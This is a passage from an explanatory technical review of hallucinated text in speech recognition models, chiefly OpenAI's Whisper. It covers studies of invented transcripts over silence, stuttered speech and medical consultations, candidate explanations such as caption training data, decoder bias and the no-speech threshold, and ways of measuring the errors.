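In December 2023, shortly after OpenAI had updated Whisper, the researchers ran the 187 clips through it again. Only 12 still produced hallucinated text, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. Some decrease was likely even without an update, because the researchers had selected clips that had failed at least once and the failures were partly random. But the 187 clips had originally produced 312 faulty transcripts, so 125 of them had failed in both earlier runs, and chance alone can't explain a fall to 12.

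The updated service's failure rate on other clips is less clear. The researchers also re-sent a random sample of 250 clips and found one new failure, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

#### The comparison with other companies

Koenecke and colleagues ran the same 187 clips through two Google systems and services from Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and found no comparable invented text. They concluded that hallucination was a problem specific to OpenAI at the time. This doesn't follow, because they had chosen clips on which Whisper had failed. Another service might hallucinate just as often on different clips.

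If a service's failures are unrelated to Whisper's and it invents text in 1.6% of all clips, slightly more than Whisper did, the chance that it invents no text in 187 clips is 0.984¹⁸⁷, or about 5%. Finding no invented text in those clips therefore doesn't rule out a rate similar to Whisper's. It does show that these services didn't share Whisper's particular weaknesses. A fair comparison would check every service's transcripts of all 13,140 clips.

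### Recordings without speech

In a 2025 study, Barański and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech. Most came from AudioSet, a collection of sounds from YouTube, and the researchers added computer-generated noise and silence. They used the collections' tags to remove anything that might contain speech or singing, and left out all music because its tags didn't reliably show whether anyone was singing.

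Whisper wrote letters or numbers for 121,378 of the recordings (40.3%). Some of that text may be a response to faint speech that the tags missed, but much of it was the same few phrases, which background conversation does not easily explain. After the researchers reduced each looped phrase to a single copy, 1,270 outputs occurred more than once, and these accounted for 67% of all cases.

| Output | Share of cases |
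|---|---|
| thank you | 24.8% |
| thanks for watching | 10.3% |
| so | 3.8% |
| thank you for watching | 2.6% |
| the | 2.5% |
| you | 2.2% |
| subtitles by the amara org community | 0.5% |

Amara is a website where volunteers write subtitles, so this credit almost certainly comes from web captions. Common words such as "so" and "the" could have come from any source.

The kind of sound made only a modest difference. In a separate test on ten-second AudioSet clips, rates ranged from 31% for background and environmental sounds to 49% for sounds whose source was unclear. Animal noises caused the most looping, often with words such as "woof".

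Clip length mattered much more. Barański and colleagues cut or joined 200 recordings to make clips of fixed lengths. They also added sounds before, after or on both sides of 80 short speech recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. The last column counts only loops and phrases from their list of common hallucinations, so it can miss other invented text.

| Length of the non-speech sound | Sound alone | Sound added to speech |
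|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 11.9% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 27.8% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 44.5% |

For sounds alone, the rate was high for very short and very long clips. At 1 and 30 seconds, about 84% of the outputs were among the 30 most common ones, compared with 47% at 10 and 20 seconds. The same sound usually produced different text when its length changed, so the sound itself doesn't determine Whisper's output.

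The results for sounds added to speech are more relevant to ordinary use than those for sounds alone, since few people deliberately transcribe recordings without speech, but many recordings have a long pause before or after someone speaks. One second of noise next to speech did almost no harm. With 30 seconds, Whisper repeated itself or wrote a stock phrase in almost half of the transcripts, even though it had transcribed the same speech correctly without the noise. These errors became noticeably more common once a file exceeded Whisper's 30-second window.

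Whisper large-v3's rate depends heavily on the clips and on what counts as text, so the 40.3% figure doesn't apply generally. Zolkepli found words in 97.0% of the model's outputs for music and 89.9% for other non-speech sounds. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.9% on another non-speech test set.

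### Stuttered speech

Hallucinated text can occur without long pauses. Sridhar and Wu, who both stutter, tested Whisper on 2,621 clips, each only three seconds long, from podcasts with people who stutter. Sridhar transcribed the clips by hand and corrected the stutter-type labels in 653 of them.

Like Koenecke and colleagues, they ran each clip twice and looked for large differences. They also flagged any transcript with more than four words that the speaker hadn't said, which can catch an invention that is the same both times. They then checked the flagged transcripts by hand. These are the shares of clips with hallucinated text:

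| Speech in the clip | Whisper large-v2 | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Stuttered, all types | 14.0% | 2.9% |
| Prolonged sounds | 15.4% | 1.5% |
| Repeated sounds, as in "j-j-just" | 22.6% | 6.9% |

Large-v2 hallucinated text about four times as often for stuttered speech as for fluent speech, and did so in more than a fifth of clips with repeated sounds. Large-v3 hallucinated much less often, but still about three times as often for stuttered speech as for fluent speech.

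Large-v2 tended to add stock phrases, foreign text or long unrelated passages, including an invitation to subscribe to a YouTube channel, while large-v3 often added just one or two words to complete a sentence. Both versions sometimes turned a stutter into animal noises or nonsense. When a speaker repeated a sound in the word "earth", large-v3 transcribed the word as "oink" six times. Sridhar and Wu call such output degrading and treat it as a new category of harm.

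The improvement may be smaller than the table suggests. The researchers ran large-v2 through OpenAI's service but large-v3 with software from Hugging Face. If that software gave identical transcripts on both runs, as it usually does without added randomness, comparing them would find nothing. The remaining check flags a transcript only when it has more than four added words, so it would miss the one- and two-word additions that large-v3 tends to make.

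The short clips are another limitation. Many end mid-sentence and give a model little context, and Whisper's WER was about 23% even for fluent speech. The rates may therefore be lower for whole conversations, though the difference between fluent and stuttered speech within the same set of clips is still informative.

### Models other than Whisper

*HALAS* shows that speech recognition models from developers other than OpenAI also invent text. Barański and colleagues ran seven models on 57,390 clips from company earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries. They chose the clips on which the models' transcripts differed most, and people listened to each one and marked the invented words. The researchers excluded some clips, including those without speech, which left 3,611.

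| Model | Clips with hallucinated text | Share of cases from its ten most common phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8% | 53% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8% | 59% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 29.4% | 66% |
| CrisperWhisper, a modified large-v2 | 21.4% | 48% |
| NVIDIA Canary-1B | 33.6% | 44% |
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-Flash | 30.4% | 34% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT v2 | 33.7% | 83% |

These rates are high because the researchers chose difficult clips, so they don't measure how often the models fail in normal use. The selection could also affect the ranking, because the three standard Whisper models tend to invent the same phrases. When they do this on a clip, their transcripts differ less and the clip is less likely to be selected.

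Parakeet, a transducer, invented text on these clips even though it has a blank label. Ten phrases accounted for 83% of its cases. All seven models commonly invented short expressions such as "you", "okay" and "thank you". GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, rated how badly each invention distorted the meaning. It classed more than a quarter of the cases as severe for Parakeet, CrisperWhisper and Whisper large-v3, and more than 38% for the two Canary models and Whisper large-v2.

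Newer models with language-model decoders also produce text from noise. On a collection of noise-only files, *Whisper-Aware LLM* found text in 25.2% of outputs from Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR and 29.3% from Fun-ASR. The researchers assembled the files themselves, and their own model had the lowest rate, 4.5%. *NIM4-ASR* (2026), a developer's comparison of its own model with several others, found no hallucinated transcripts from any of them on three benchmarks of ordinary speech, two in Mandarin and one in English.

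Little independent evidence exists on how often the leading commercial services of late 2026 invent text. Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven systems in October and November, including services from OpenAI, Google, Meta, ElevenLabs and Zoom, but their clearest results are about missing words. Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same WER on quiet English speech, 7.4% and 7.3%. When the speaker whispered, Zoom Scribe left out 28% of the words, two AssemblyAI models left out more than a quarter, and OpenAI's service left out 1%. A service can avoid inventing text by discarding uncertain audio, but it may then discard quiet speech too.

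Their definition of invented text is also narrow, covering only text produced for a clip without speech or a stock phrase that replaces everything the speaker said. Under it, the mixing-bowl sentence would count only as nine extra words, because it follows a mostly correct transcript.

General-purpose models that accept audio give mixed results. *MECAT* (2025) includes several models' descriptions of two clips without discernible speech. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported no speech, but Gemini 3 Flash described a man talking continuously, and a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni quoted the words "I'm gonna be a daddy". Two clips are only anecdotal evidence, and the models were writing descriptions rather than transcripts.

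### Reports from people who use transcripts

Burke and Schellmann (2024) interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers for the Associated Press article *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*. Their accounts suggest a much larger problem than the 1.4% hallucination rate reported in *Careless Whisper*. A researcher studying public meetings found hallucinations in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected. An engineer found them in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts, and a developer found them in nearly all of the 26,000 transcripts he made.

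Much of the difference could come from the length of the recordings. The clips in *Careless Whisper* lasted about ten seconds, and about 1.2% of the transcripts contained invented text. If every ten seconds of a longer recording carried the same risk, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one invention in a recording of n clips would be:

1 − (1 − 0.012)ⁿ

At a rate of about 1% per sentence, the chance that a transcript contains invented text is about 52% for ten minutes of audio and 99% for an hour. This is a rough estimate, because Whisper processes long recordings in 30-second windows and invented passages may cluster. But even a rate this low is compatible with finding invented text in most meeting transcripts.

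The interviews are still weak evidence of how often hallucinations occur. The article doesn't describe how the three people defined or checked hallucinations, and journalists investigating a fault are more likely to hear from people who have noticed it. The article also isn't fully independent of *Careless Whisper*, since Schellmann co-authored both. The article's figure of 187 hallucinations in more than 13,000 clips matches that study's results.

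The article is more useful for showing where people relied on Whisper. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool from the company Nabla to transcribe and summarise consultations. The tool used a version of Whisper that Nabla had adapted to medical language, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits. The company said that it was addressing hallucinations and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note. But it deleted the audio, citing data safety, so clinicians couldn't check a note against the recording.

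Deaf people who use captions face a similar difficulty, because they can't check the text against the audio. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it was studying how to reduce hallucinations and used feedback in its updates. It had already advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts".

### Errors in AI-written medical notes

AI scribes, which write up medical consultations, usually work in two stages. A speech recogniser transcribes the conversation, and a language model turns the transcript into a note. Either stage can invent, omit or change something, so a false statement in the note doesn't necessarily come from a hallucinated transcript.

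The Auditor General of Ontario found many errors in such notes. Before approving scribes for use in the Canadian province, officials gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated appointments, and medical professionals assessed the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) gives these results for the 20 approved vendors:

| Error in the notes | Vendors | Likely source |
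|---|---|---|
| Invented findings or treatment steps, such as blood tests nobody had mentioned | 9 | Probably the language model |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 | Either stage |
| Missing details about mental health in at least one note | 17 | Either stage, more likely the language model |

The last column is inferred from how the systems work, since the evaluators judged only the finished notes. For example, some notes included a statement that the doctor had found "no masses". A recogniser could have caused this only by inventing a remark about an examination, whereas a language model might add it because medical notes often contain such findings. A wrong drug name is harder to attribute, because the recogniser could have confused two names that sound alike or the language model could have replaced an unfamiliar name with a common one.

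Two simulated appointments are too few to estimate an error rate for real consultations. The results may also make the vendors' products look better than they are, because the vendors produced the notes on their own premises and could have run each recording several times before choosing a note. However, they had to declare that they hadn't edited the notes.

Patients in England have reported similar mistakes. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), from the official patient watchdog Healthwatch England, combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 accounts from people who chose to respond to a survey. The poll measured attitudes, so only the accounts describe errors. One patient, who was also a healthcare professional, noticed a false diagnosis in a summary and had it corrected. Another found a clinic letter more accurate than some earlier ones. Healthwatch England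 says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians make in their own notes.

The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) describes more cases, drawing on a *Guardian* report. In one case, a scribe omitted "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which means no sign of a type of nerve damage, and recorded "demyelination". Another summary omitted an instruction to get a repeat prescription. In a third case, a scribe replaced a drug with one that had a similar name, which may be a mishearing.

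The Next Web argues that these patients were all misled by real sentences that the software had got slightly wrong, not by invented facts, but another case in the same article doesn't fit. A note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. If that account is right, the system invented the instruction, but the finished note can't show which stage was responsible. Finding out would require the recogniser's transcript and the audio to check it against.

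## Why models invent text

Research on Whisper offers four main explanations for its invented text. They can all be true at once, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | Training captions put sign-offs and credits over audio without speech | A model trained without those captions should not write them |
| Language model | The decoder continues fluently when the audio tells it little | Models with weaker decoders should invent less |
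| Decoding procedure | The software carries errors forward and lets loops continue | Different settings should change how much the same model invents |
| No-speech signal | Whisper's estimate that nobody is speaking is too low, or the software makes poor use of it | A better estimate or threshold should remove most text written over silence |

### Text learnt from captions

The caption explanation has three premises:

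1. Whisper's training data contained many segments without speech that had captions anyway.
2. Some of those captions, such as sign-offs and subtitling credits, recurred often enough for the model to learn them.
3. When Whisper later processes similar audio, it writes the same captions again.

Subtitle credits are the best evidence that Whisper's training data included captions that nobody spoke. Hardly anyone says "subtitles by the Amara.org community" aloud, so Whisper almost certainly learnt the phrase from segments in which nobody said it. It could have learnt "thanks for watching" from accurate captions, because people do say that in videos. "Transcript Emily Beynon", which also looks like a credit, is among the 30 most common outputs that Barański and colleagues got from sounds without speech. OpenAI has never released the training data, so outsiders can't check how many segments had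 captions that nobody spoke.

If the second premise is right, the invented text should come from a limited set of phrases that differ by language. Zolkepli reports that Whisper writes the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching" over audio that contains neither. He also ran large-v3 on 4,421 clips in which a voice activity detector had found no speech. The output exactly matched an entry in a list of 40,891 known invented phrases for 53.6% of these clips, compared with about 20% of clips of speech from the same collection. But a match shows only that Whisper repeats itself, and doesn't show that the phrase came from a caption, because most of the list is text that Whisper had already written over other wordless audio.

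Evidence for the third premise is mixed. Whisper often writes different text when only the length of a sound changes, so it has not simply learnt to match each sound with a caption. But complete silence does seem to prompt stock phrases. When Barański and colleagues added silence to speech recordings, 67.5% of the faulty transcripts they detected contained an entry from their list of commonly invented phrases, compared with 21.6% when they added other sounds.

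The main objection to the caption explanation is that many inventions are neither sign-offs nor credits. Whisper's addition about a mixing bowl and its stories of violence don't look like either. In the tests on sounds without speech, "I'm not sure what I'm doing here" was slightly more common than the Amara credit, and one output was an obscene threat. Captions for films and audiobooks also contain stories and violence, which could explain where Whisper learnt such sentences, but not why it writes them when nobody has said them.

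### The speaker-name case

Early Whisper models tended to guess speakers' names, which is the clearest documented case of a captioning convention causing invented text. Suppose 60% of interview captions in the training data begin with the speaker's name. A well-trained model will then give names a combined probability of about 60% at the start of an interview, even if nothing in the audio identifies the speaker. The software has to output some text, so it often writes a plausible but wrong name.

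The guesses stopped when Radford and colleagues briefly trained the models further on transcripts without names. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between Whisper's output and captions, because changing the training text changed the behaviour.

The case is limited evidence about silence. The names appeared in transcripts of speech, where the model correctly detected that someone was talking. Radford and colleagues also did not report how often Whisper guessed names before and after the extra training. And they could select transcripts without names fairly easily, whereas removing text that nobody spoke requires checking each caption against the audio.

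### Experiments with wrong training labels

Other researchers have added wrong labels to training data to see what a model learns from them. The first experiments were in machine translation, where models also sometimes write fluent text unrelated to their input. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English models on 160,000 sentence pairs plus 21,000 wrong ones, about 12% of the total. They built the wrong pairs in four ways, trained a model on each version and read its translations of 21 test sentences.

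Frieske and Shi adapted this design to speech in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*. They started with 360 hours of audiobooks from LibriSpeech and added 10,000 utterances with the wrong transcripts, about 8% of the data. They later doubled the number of wrong transcripts to make the patterns clearer. The WERs below are averages over four LibriSpeech test sets for the models trained with 8% wrong transcripts.

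| Wrong pairs added | Translations of 21 sentences | Speech WER | Main effect on speech recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No invented text | 11.4% | Few inventions |
| Different inputs, each with a different wrong text | 7 unrelated to the source | 13.9% | More inventions when the audio starts with noise |
| Different inputs, all with one of a few wrong texts | 9 unrelated, 8 of them copied from training | 27.4% | Mostly copies of the repeated texts |
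| A few repeated inputs with many wrong texts | 16 with looping | 12.2% | Little change |
| A few wrong pairs, each repeated many times | The wrong texts, word for word | 15.4% | More looping |

The third row is the closest to subtitling credits, which put the same text over many different sounds. In both experiments, the model learnt to copy the repeated text for new inputs. The translation model did this even though its score on an ordinary test set hardly changed (33.3 BLEU, against 33.7 without wrong pairs). A developer who checked only that score would probably have missed the problem.

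The second row helps to answer the objection about stories and violence. In that row, every wrong text was different, so the model had no stock phrase to copy. Frieske and Shi still found more invented text after they added a second of noise to the start of each test recording, and it generally didn't match sentences in the training data. One invention, about an Annabel and an Aunt Rachel, reads like a passage from a novel, which is expected from a model trained on audiobooks. Misaligned web captions are wrong in a similar way, since each pairs a sound with a real sentence from another moment, so they could encourage Whisper to invent stories that appear in no caption.

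In this experiment, noise spread through the whole recording caused more misheard words but not more invented text. Frieske and Shi added this noise only during testing. The "noise" they put in the training data consisted entirely of wrong transcripts.

These experiments show that wrong labels can cause a model to invent text, but they don't show that wrong labels caused Whisper's inventions. The experiments attached wrong labels to speech or written sentences, not to silence, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether close to 8% of Whisper's labels were wrong. The translation results also come from only 21 sentences. In the opposite direction, from English to German, repeated wrong texts led to two inventions.

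Frieske and Shi automatically flagged output as invented if it was fluent but had many errors and little similarity in meaning to the reference. When 8% of the training labels were wrong, this method found invented text in 8% of test recordings for the model trained on repeated texts and in 1% to 2% for the other models.

#### Memorised examples

Raunak and colleagues also tested whether models are more likely to invent text for examples they have memorised. They trained ten models on random subsets of the data and calculated a memorisation value for each sentence pair:

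memorisation = average score when the pair was in training − average score when it was not

The score measures how closely the model's translation matches the reference. A high value means the model translates the sentence well only if it has trained on that exact pair. The researchers then put a common word in front of each sentence, and the translation changed completely for 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences and for one of 100 others. With a coarser score that counted only exact matches, the figures were eight and four.

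If speech recognition works the same way, a small disturbance at the start of a recording could make a model output unrelated text instead of a transcript it had memorised. This is why Frieske and Shi put noise at the start of recordings. They did not measure memorisation, so the link between memorisation and invented text remains untested for speech.

#### Training on a model's own inventions

Training one model on another's output can multiply invented text. Raunak and colleagues used software to flag probable inventions in their original training translations and in their models' new translations of the same sentences. It flagged 41 of the original translations, 120 from the model trained without added errors, and 688 from the model trained on repeated wrong texts.

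OpenAI made most of large-v3's training transcripts with large-v2, so stock phrases could have become more common in the same way. But in Zolkepli's tests, large-v3 wrote words for fewer clips of room tone than large-v2 did (62% against 86%), and also did better on music and other sounds. If training on these transcripts did reinforce some inventions, other changes more than offset this on these tests.

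### A decoder that continues the text

The language-model explanation starts from the decoder's use of both the audio and the text so far. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a transcript is proportional to two factors:

P(text | audio) ∝ P(audio | text) × P(text)

The probability of a transcript given the audio depends on how likely the sound would be if someone had spoken the text, and on how common the text is in general. If the audio is too unclear to favour one transcript over another, how common the text is determines the output, so the model writes something common and fluent. The model can also output an empty transcript, but OpenAI made empty transcripts less common in training by using only a sample of the segments without speech.

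This explanation works well for mumbled speech but less well for silence. Speaking into a microphone is very unlikely to produce a silent recording, so silence should be strong evidence for an empty transcript. To explain why Whisper writes text over silence, we must also assume that it has not learnt to use this evidence properly.

The mixing-bowl sentence fits the explanation because it continues the subject of butter, which a stock credit would not do. Differences between designs also give the explanation some support. On UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noises, an NVIDIA CTC model wrote text for 13.5% of clips, while Whisper large-v3 did so for almost all of them. But the two models also had different training data, and NVIDIA's Parakeet, a transducer, invents text on difficult speech as well.

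Whisper's turbo model is a better comparison because it is closely related to large-v3 but has four decoder layers instead of 32. In Zolkepli's tests, it wrote words about as often as large-v3 over room tone and music, and somewhat less often over other sounds (80.7% of clips against 89.9%). This suggests that decoder depth is not the main cause of invented text.

### Switching off parts of the decoder

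Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, looked for the parts of large-v3's decoder that contribute most to invented text. Each decoder layer has 20 self-attention heads, which let the model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. The researchers switched off one head number at a time across the decoder's layers and ran the model on the 8,732 clips in UrbanSound8K, each up to four seconds long. They counted any output as a hallucination.

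Switching off head 1 lowered the rate by more than 30%, the largest effect of any single head. The researchers also tried combinations of heads 0, 1, 6 and 11. They then switched all the heads back on and retrained only heads 1, 6 and 11, using 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts. The last two columns give the WER on LibriSpeech's clean and harder recordings.

| Version of large-v3 | Noise clips with text | WER, clean | WER, harder |
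|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Heads 1 and 6 off | 50.16% | 5.70% | 5.48% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 off | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Heads 0, 1, 6 and 11 off | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 retrained, three passes | 69.79% | 2.16% | 4.08% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 retrained, five passes | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Whole decoder retrained, three passes | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

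Training for five passes over the noise recordings removed most of the invented text and barely affected the transcription of clean speech. The number of outputs longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91. Retraining the whole decoder on empty transcripts removed almost all invented text but made the model useless for transcribing speech.

Wang and colleagues conclude that three of the 20 heads cause more than 75% of the hallucinations. Each head number covers one head in each of 32 layers, so the three amount to 96 of the decoder's 640 self-attention heads, and the cause is less concentrated than it sounds. The numbering is also arbitrary, so head 1 in one layer has no built-in connection to head 1 in the next. Switching off heads 1 and 11 together left more invented text than switching off head 1 alone, so the effects don't simply add.

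The researchers also say that the 12 heads whose removal raised the rate are robust to noise. But the original model already wrote text for all but about three of the 8,732 clips, so removing a head could have increased the number of clips with text by only about three.

A more important gap is that the study didn't test other heads for comparison. If retraining heads 2, 7 and 12 on silence worked equally well, the original three would not be special. Zolkepli's results give some reason to doubt that they are. He fine-tuned large-v3 with small sets of added weights, on a mixture of speech and wordless audio. When he added the weights only to the attention parts of the model, it still wrote words for 76% to 91% of the 4,421 clips without speech. When he also added them to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, the range was 24% to 81%. Including the feed-forward layers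 lowered the rate in all 15 matched comparisons. The two studies used different training recordings and test clips, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they leave it unclear which parts of the model matter most.

In Calm-Whisper, the original model's whole output for 55.2% of the clips was "so". Before that word, the decoder had only tokens for settings, such as the language and the task. Although self-attention can draw on earlier text, the heads therefore cannot have been helping the model to continue a sentence for most of these clips. They may instead affect how it responds to the settings tokens.

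### Windows, earlier text and loops

Whisper's software transcribes long recordings in 30-second windows and can give the decoder the previous window's transcript as context. If that transcript contains an invented sentence, the decoder may continue it. The decoder can also keep repeating the same text within a window, because each repetition makes another one more likely.

These mechanisms can't explain most of the text that models invent for short sounds. The clips in UrbanSound8K fit easily into one window and have no earlier transcript, yet Whisper large-v3 produced text for nearly all of them. The mechanisms are a more plausible explanation for long recordings, where the failure rate rises once a file exceeds 30 seconds. Barański and colleagues suggest that this rise is partly because Whisper's software applies extra rules to longer files.

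Earlier text seems particularly important for loops. Barański and colleagues found loops in only 9% of the invented transcripts when they tested sounds without speech, but in about 80% when they added similar sounds to speech recordings. Real speech gives the model words to repeat. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the count for speech recordings includes only loops and listed phrases.

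They also varied the number of candidate transcripts that the software keeps during beam search. One might expect a more thorough search to help, but it made the results worse:

| Candidates kept | Recordings with a loop or listed phrase | With a listed phrase | With a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5% | 4.9% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 28.0% | 13.1% | 17.1% |
| 5 | 28.2% | 14.8% | 15.2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published shares, and some recordings contain both faults. Keeping more candidates tripled the number of stock phrases but hardly changed the number of loops. Beam search looks for the transcript with the highest overall probability, so it probably found more stock phrases because the model assigns them high probability, which would mean the fault lies in the model rather than the search.

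Looping also depends on the model. Using the same decoding settings for both models, Zolkepli found loops in 4.7% of turbo's transcripts of FLEURS recordings and 0.9% of large-v3's. On clips chosen because large-v3 had looped on them, turbo looped only 17.2% of the time.

Zolkepli concludes that invented text over silence comes from the model's weights, not the decoding procedure. The failures on short clips support this conclusion, but his experiments don't settle the question because he did not run his planned comparison of 34 decoding configurations.

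### A weak or badly used no-speech signal

The decoder that writes the transcript also produces the no-speech probability. Aparin and colleagues explain that the software discards a segment only if this probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the written tokens is below −1. The second condition means that the typical token probability is below about 37%.

Text is discarded only when the no-speech probability is high and the model's confidence in the text is low, so invented text is kept if the model is confident in it. Aparin and colleagues report that for many invented transcripts, the model is confident in the text and also gives silence a low no-speech probability. This suggests that the no-speech probability and the rule that uses it are separately at fault.

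Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, varied the no-speech threshold, which helps to distinguish these faults. They tested Whisper medium on three collections of sounds without speech and on LibriSpeech:

| No-speech threshold | Non-speech clips with text | Speech clips wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 42.8% | 0.09% |
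| 0.6 (default) | 29.5% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 20.4% | 0.35% |
| 0.4 | 13.1% | 0.80% |

For the medium model, the default rule doesn't make full use of the no-speech probability. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 removed more than half of the invented text and rejected fewer than one in a hundred speech clips. It would probably reject a larger share of mumbled or distant speech, since the LibriSpeech clips come from audiobooks. For large-v3, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 only reduced the rate of invented text from about 47% to 46%. The model's no-speech probability is evidently too low for many of these clips, so a small change to the threshold can't fix the problem.

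Whisper's training format may contribute to invented text. In training segments without speech, the no-speech token takes the place of the language token. But users often set the language themselves, as Barański and colleagues did. The software then supplies the English token, which in training would nearly always have preceded text. The model would therefore have been trained on few examples of an empty transcript after that token. Zolkepli's fine-tuning added such examples by pairing wordless clips with a language token and an empty transcript.

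Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala have more direct evidence that the signal matters. When they altered the decoder's internal activations, the no-speech probability rose for wordless audio and the software rejected far more of it. But the decoder may not be the only source of the problem. Aparin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output to predict which wordless clips Whisper's filter would fail to reject. Given one clip that got through and one that didn't, the classifier correctly identified the one that got through about 77% of the time for large-v3, compared with 50% for guessing.

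That result is less surprising than it sounds, because the decoder gets all its information about the audio from the encoder. The encoder's output must therefore differ between clips that the decoder treats differently. The experiment shows that a simple formula can detect some of that difference, but it doesn't show that the encoder made the mistake.

The no-speech explanation also applies only to segments in which nobody speaks. The sentence about a mixing bowl came after real speech, so even with a perfect no-speech signal, the software would have been correct to keep the segment. Explaining that sentence requires one of the other three explanations.

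### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most direct test of the caption explanation would be to train two copies of the same model on the open OLMoASR collection, one with the captions that appear over audio without speech and one without them. Researchers could then test both on silence, music and speech with long pauses. If the second model wrote no credits but still invented stories, those captions would explain only part of the problem. Researchers could also train a third copy with an artificial phrase in place of the credits. If it wrote that phrase over silence, the phrase could only have come from the captions.

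None of the studies discussed here ran this experiment. Ngo and colleagues trained OLMoASR models on differently filtered captions but compared them only on recordings of speech. Frieske and Shi came closest, using audiobooks with wrong labels.

To test the language-model explanation, researchers could train a CTC model and an encoder-decoder model on identical captions. They could also give Whisper's decoder the same uninformative encoder output while varying the earlier text. If the decoder is continuing the earlier text, the text it invents should be on the same subject, but if it has learnt to link silence with credits, it should write credits whatever came before. Calm-Whisper's comparison with a CTC model doesn't separate the effect of model design from that of training data, and its retraining experiment needs a control in which other attention heads are retrained.

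Zolkepli's fine-tuning experiments rule out one strong version of the language-model explanation, that a decoder like Whisper's is bound to write over silence. He compared 33 pairs of fine-tuned models. Both models in a pair trained on wordless audio with empty transcripts, but one also trained on 22,845 synthetic recordings of voices speaking Whisper's stock phrases. The model trained on the extra recordings wrote words over fewer wordless clips in 31 pairs, and in 32 it recognised more of the phrases when a voice actually said them. Suitable training can therefore teach Whisper to tell a spoken "thanks for watching" from silence without a new design. However, these results don't show why Whisper invented text in the first place, and the two training sets also differed in size and in their share of empty transcripts (77% without the synthetic recordings and 47% with them).

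Newer models whose decoder is a large language model, trained mostly on written text, could also help show where invented text comes from. If they output subtitling credits over silence, the credits could come from that written text or from the captions used in speech training, but a strong preference for credits over other common text would point to the captions. In tests, these models have output text over noise, but the available comparisons measure how often this happens, not which phrases appear.

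## Measuring hallucination and robustness

Suppose recognisers A and B each transcribe the same 1,000 clips of 15 words each. A makes 600 single-word mistakes, such as "batter" for "butter", scattered across the clips. B makes 450 such mistakes, but in ten clips it also adds a 15-word sentence that nobody spoke. Each has 600 errors in 15,000 words, so each has a word error rate (WER) of 4%. If B had made one fewer single-word mistake, it would rank above A on WER.

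The two differ in the share of clips with invented text, which is 0% for A and 1% for B. The difference might not matter to someone searching a podcast archive, but it probably would to a doctor relying on the transcript of a consultation, because invented sentences are harder to spot than misheard words.

Hallucination rates can also differ between sets of real recordings with similar WERs. Atwany and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 had almost the same WER on mock medical consultations (19.2%) and Supreme Court recordings (18.8%). But by their count, it hallucinated in 4.5% of the medical clips and 15.4% of the court clips.

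### Ways of counting invented text

Researchers have several alternatives to WER, and each misses something.

| Method | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count any text written over wordless audio | Recordings without speech | Ignores sentences added to real speech |
| Compare two runs on the same clip | Software whose output varies | Misses text invented the same way twice |
| Ask a language model to classify errors | A reference transcript | The language model can't check the audio |
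| Score different types of error separately | A reference transcript | A high score doesn't identify invented words |
| Have people listen and mark the invented words | Many hours of work | Too slow for large tests |

The simplest way to measure hallucination is to count the text a model outputs for audio without words, because the correct transcript is empty and nobody has to judge what a word sounds like. But a system that never outputs anything would get a perfect score, so evaluations need to report the hallucination rate alongside the false-rejection rate, the share of clips containing speech that a system wrongly discards.

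A test can also specify the likely error in advance. *MondegreensEval* uses 190 pairs of phrases that sound nearly identical but mean different things. A speech synthesiser reads one phrase, and the test measures how often the model outputs the other. The test aims to find out when a decoder's bias towards likely text overrides unclear audio. These errors are mishearings rather than hallucinations because the wrong phrase resembles the audio, but the same bias may contribute to both.

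### Scores for different types of error

*Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models* (Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) introduced SHALLOW. It compares a transcript with its reference and gives four scores instead of one, where a higher score is worse.

The lexical score counts word errors, as WER does, but gives more weight to insertions:

lexical score = 0.5 × inserted + 0.3 × substituted + 0.2 × deleted

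Each term is a share of the word count. The score becomes 1 if the share of inserted words is 1 and those words aren't fillers such as "uhm".

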